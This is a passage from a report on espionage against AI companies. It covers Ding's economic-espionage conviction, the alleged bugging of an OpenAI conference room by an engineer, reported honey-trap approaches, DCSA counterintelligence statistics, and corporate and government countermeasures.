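The jury had to consider China because of how prosecutors charged the case. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* announced four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 prosecutors replaced these with 14 counts, covering seven categories of trade secret under two laws. For theft of trade secrets, a jury must find that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew or intended that the theft would harm the owner. Economic espionage also requires that the defendant knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, its agent or a "foreign instrumentality". A foreign instrumentality is an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns,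 controls or sponsors.

Neither law requires proof that a foreign government asked for the secrets or ever received them. The evidence about China mostly concerned Ding's intentions. He had applied to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, writing that he would help China reach an international level of computing power. The Justice Department also reports evidence that he meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government with an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

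The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after an 11-day trial. It deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, and said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". That phrase suggests Ding was working for the government, which the jury did not have to decide. The evidence fits an entrepreneur who stole for his own company and expected the Chinese state to benefit and perhaps to support him.

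### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked for OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. He is charged with one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, and has pleaded not guilty. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) dates the installation to about 28 September.

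*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes the affidavit in which the FBI agent alleges that, about six weeks before the installation, Alfozan asked OpenAI's internal AI assistant which meeting rooms held six or more people and where staff usually met outside partners. Experts at the 2025 workshop on protecting training methods had feared that such assistants would show employees work they had no permission to see. But the alleged questions were about room sizes and locations, which many employees have ordinary reasons to look up, so a filter for confidential material would probably have let them through. The agent also describes requests for help building an encrypted recorder, sent from a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife, whom prosecutors have not charged.

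The conference room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. Cameras elsewhere in the building recorded Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, according to Gioino. *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says they recorded him there on half a dozen occasions. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says this camera filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October. Security staff found a second recorder in a bag he left in another room that day.

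OpenAI said it had used its own models to understand the device and trace it to an employee, whom it then dismissed. The company could not read the memory card, so at the time of the arrest nobody had shown that the device had captured a conversation. Prosecutors don't have to prove that it did, because the charge covers an attempt. OpenAI reported no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegation is true, the device was meant to capture what executives said to one another and to visitors, including government officials.

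Prosecutors have since described much more evidence. *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), from the small local outlet Focal News, reports that investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, including at least one with representatives of a foreign government. They also found AI-generated transcripts, which they say Alfozan had sorted by date and content. IANS reports hundreds of audio files on his computer. Both numbers could be right if only some of the files contain meetings. If any of these recordings are from before 28 September, the eavesdropping lasted longer than the two days the device spent behind the television. Prosecutors say they are still investigating what he intended to do with the files.

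### The alleged Saudi ties

Prosecutors have cited Alfozan's connections to Saudi Arabia as reasons to keep him in jail until trial. On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse found a significant risk that he would not return to court and ordered him held. According to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), prosecutors pointed to his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family. Focal News reports that the two used WhatsApp to discuss AI projects in the kingdom, and that he wrote to people at the Saudi communications ministry.

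The family had one-way tickets to Riyadh for 12 October, which prosecutors say the Saudi government had booked. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles also offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount.

On 24 November the same judge released him on a $1 million bond. Alfozan has to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes Tse: "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with acting for a foreign government. According to his lawyer's court filing, prosecutors conceded that they had found nothing new to suggest that he stole trade secrets or worked as an unregistered Saudi agent.

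The judge's two decisions concern whether Alfozan would return for trial. Someone may be a flight risk if a foreign government would help him leave, whether or not he spied for it. The messages about AI projects could be from a paid agent contacting a client or an engineer looking for a job in his home country. A consulate may offer bail to protect a source or to help a citizen in trouble.

Prosecutors asked the court on 25 November to revoke his release. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that the hearing was set for 3 December. His lawyer says he has followed every condition and will not flee. News reports published that day described the motion but no ruling. A KQED photo caption and the Focal News article both say the footage from 5 October shows him planting the recorder, but OpenAI's staff had found it five days earlier.

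Prosecutors had to prove that Ding meant or expected to benefit China, but in Alfozan's case they could win a conviction without establishing whom the recordings were for.

### Approaches in person

Most approaches in bars, at gyms and at conferences never lead to a charge, because starting a conversation isn't a crime. Evidence of these approaches comes mainly from people describing what happened to them or their colleagues.

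According to IANS, an engineer in Google's AI division told *The New York Times* that a woman approached him at a New York gym in 2026. She claimed to come from a small Californian town near where he had grown up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He became suspicious and reported her to Google's security team, which later told him she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account to the newspaper, which makes it more likely to be accurate, but the conclusion that she was probably a spy still depends on the security team's unpublished reasons.

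A member of that team estimated that suspected honey traps had nearly doubled over the last year. In a honey trap, the collector uses romance or sex to get information from someone or gain a hold over them. The team member was well placed to notice a change, but without the underlying numbers, nobody can tell how large it was. If Google had recorded five suspected cases in one year and ten in the next, a rise at least that large would occur about 15% of the time even if the true rate had stayed the same. With 50 cases and then 100, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

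Even a large rise could come from better reporting. The *Times* found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all given staff advice in 2026, such as to avoid strangers at industry events or not to drink alone in hotel bars. Employees who have just read such advice are more likely to report a friendly stranger than employees who haven't. The advice may also make innocent meetings look suspicious, particularly in an industry where people change jobs often and go to conferences to meet strangers.

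Some companies had discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad. This would deny those employees opportunities because of their sex and marital status, and a collector could approach someone else. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, suggests watching for a relationship that moves unusually fast, or one in which the other person keeps asking about sensitive business, wants to meet influential colleagues, or encourages secrecy. He adds that executives may be too emotionally involved to listen by the time a security officer raises concerns.

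That problem is central to the Nvidia affair. Press reports say surveillance showed the woman close to Jensen Huang passing information to Beijing. China denies this, and Nvidia's board, which is investigating, doesn't think the relationship compromised company secrets. The public evidence consists of officials' beliefs and press accounts of surveillance, and no trial has tested it.

### Counting suspicious contacts

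The best-known official figures come from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees companies and universities the government has cleared for secret work. These organisations report suspicious contacts, and the agency's analysts decide which were probably foreign attempts to get sensitive information or technology. This report takes the agency's figures for fiscal 2024 and 2025 from IANS, and the one for 2021 from HSToday. The fiscal year ends on 30 September.

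| Fiscal year | Reports received | Incidents identified | Incidents per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Nearly 24,000 | "Thousands" | Not known |
| 2024 | About 32,000 | More than 2,700 | About 8 |
| 2025 | More than 22,000 | About 2,900 | About 13 |

Between 2024 and 2025, incidents rose by about 7% while reports fell by about 30%, so whether spying appears to be increasing depends on which figure is quoted. The fall in reports is less striking over a longer period, because it returned them to roughly their 2021 level.

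Neither figure measures collection against AI. Cleared organisations make aircraft, ships, sensors and much else, and DCSA (2026) names aeronautic systems and software among the technologies that foreign collectors sought most. The software category may include work on AI, but the agency's summary doesn't count it separately. An AI company whose staff do no cleared work has no duty to report to DCSA, so many approaches like the one at the New York gym could go uncounted.

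The number of incidents also depends on how alert people are and how the agency classifies what they report:

incidents identified = attempts × share noticed × share reported × share the agency accepts

Suppose collectors make 10,000 attempts in both years, contractors report 75% of those they notice, and the agency accepts 90% of those reports. (These figures are invented.) If contractors notice 40% of the attempts in the first year and 43% in the second, the agency identifies 2,700 incidents in the first year and about 2,900 in the second. A small rise in the share of attempts that contractors notice could therefore explain the entire increase.

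Reports also include false alarms, so the number of reports can move in the opposite direction from the number of incidents. If contractors stopped reporting obvious mass advertising emails, reports would fall but incidents would not. A stricter rule about what to report would increase the number of reports. Fewer reports with more incidents might mean that contractors have become better at recognising real attempts, that analysts have become more willing to accept reports as real, or that collectors have become more active.

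In January 2026 DCSA began a campaign urging contractors to watch for unsolicited contact and encourage employees to report it. The campaign started after fiscal 2025 ended, so it did not affect the latest figures. If it works, the next count will rise even if collectors' activity stays the same.

Classification matters particularly for job applications, because a foreign résumé may come from an intelligence officer, someone using a false identity to earn a salary, or a graduate who wants a job. In the agency's previous report, résumés accounted for 28% of collection attempts, the largest share of any method. Paid consultations and other requests to experts made up another 21%. Organisations from East Asia and the Pacific accounted for 43% of all incidents, but contractors who have heard many warnings about China may also be more likely to report contacts from that region.

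Officials have given different totals for the serious cases. ALXnow's *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference* (2025) reports that the agency's head, David Cattler, counted 3,000 to 4,000 out of more than 32,000 reports. In Air University's *Agency protects DOD classified work from adversaries*, another official cites "4,000 or 5,000 credible reports" out of about 30,000 a year. Both ranges are higher than the 2,700 incidents in the published report. The officials may have spoken loosely or used a lower threshold for "serious" and "credible" than the analysts used for an incident. These differences are larger than the rise of about 200 between the last two reports.

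Congress's auditor, GAO, found that DCSA conducts less than 40% of its required inspections of contractors' facilities, so contractors that fail to report may go years without an inspection. GAO also found that DCSA's computer system lacks the tools to identify risks and regional trends easily, which makes it harder for DCSA to explain why its figures change.

### What companies and the government have done

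Companies have responded partly by hiring people who used to work in intelligence. Ma reports that, besides Anthropic's recruits, OpenAI hired 22 people for counterintelligence in 2026, up from nine in 2025, and Nvidia hired 16. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Christopher Falkenberg, a security consultant and former Secret Service agent, says there are not enough experienced people to meet the demand. The government may lose some of its specialists as a result.

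Hiring alone did not prevent the incident at OpenAI. According to Constantin, an FBI veteran had been the company's head of corporate security since August 2025, more than a year before staff found the recorder. Only executives and their assistants could book the conference room, and Alfozan had no permission to use it, but the booking rule did not physically block entry. The FBI says the new camera later filmed him inside.

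Physical controls address that weakness more directly. OpenAI now has turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Searches for hidden devices also help, though a weekly search could miss a recorder that someone plants on Monday and removes on Thursday. Cameras in meeting rooms make planting a device riskier, but their footage can become a target if it shows faces, screens or whiteboards. Putting the camera outside the door avoids much of that problem.

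Anthropic has also recruited from US intelligence for roles that involve looking for risks among its own staff. Ding's case suggests that such work can help by connecting separate warning signs. His uploads, outside business and trip to China were each known to somebody or recorded somewhere, but Google connected them only after he had resigned. A company that checks for such combinations will also find employees with harmless side projects and families abroad, so it needs a way to ask questions before it accuses anyone.

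The US government can contribute information that companies lack. IANS reports that in NSPM-11, a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president directed agencies to work with AI companies that want help protecting their technology, for instance with vetting staff. An agency might know that an applicant's former employer is a front for a foreign intelligence service. If the agency keeps such information secret, applicants may find it hard to challenge, and a company that receives only a vague warning may reject them to be safe. Cooperation is voluntary, so a company can decline help and remain vulnerable, even if its weaknesses matter to national security.

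The NSA, which had already helped write the September advisory on distillation, says it is working with AI laboratories to counter foreign services. In the statement Lotz quotes, the agency also denies reports that it is slowing technological progress. The statement doesn't describe what the NSA and the laboratories do together, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the work has stopped any collection.

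In early 2023 the Biden administration created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint effort by the Justice and Commerce Departments against technology theft. It had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. Six people told the *Times* that the Trump administration later disbanded it. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a new Super Intelligence Task Force to guard against misuse of advanced AI by foreign states, criminals and others, a broader task than prosecuting theft.

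The *Times* reported that the administration had shown little interest in the problem. A White House official replied that it had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology. NSPM-11 and the new task force support that reply, but they don't resolve the criticism about the strike force. Counting prosecutions after 2024 would be one way to check whether the strike force's work has continued elsewhere, although a drop could also mean that prosecutors have found fewer thefts or kept some cases out of court to protect secret sources.
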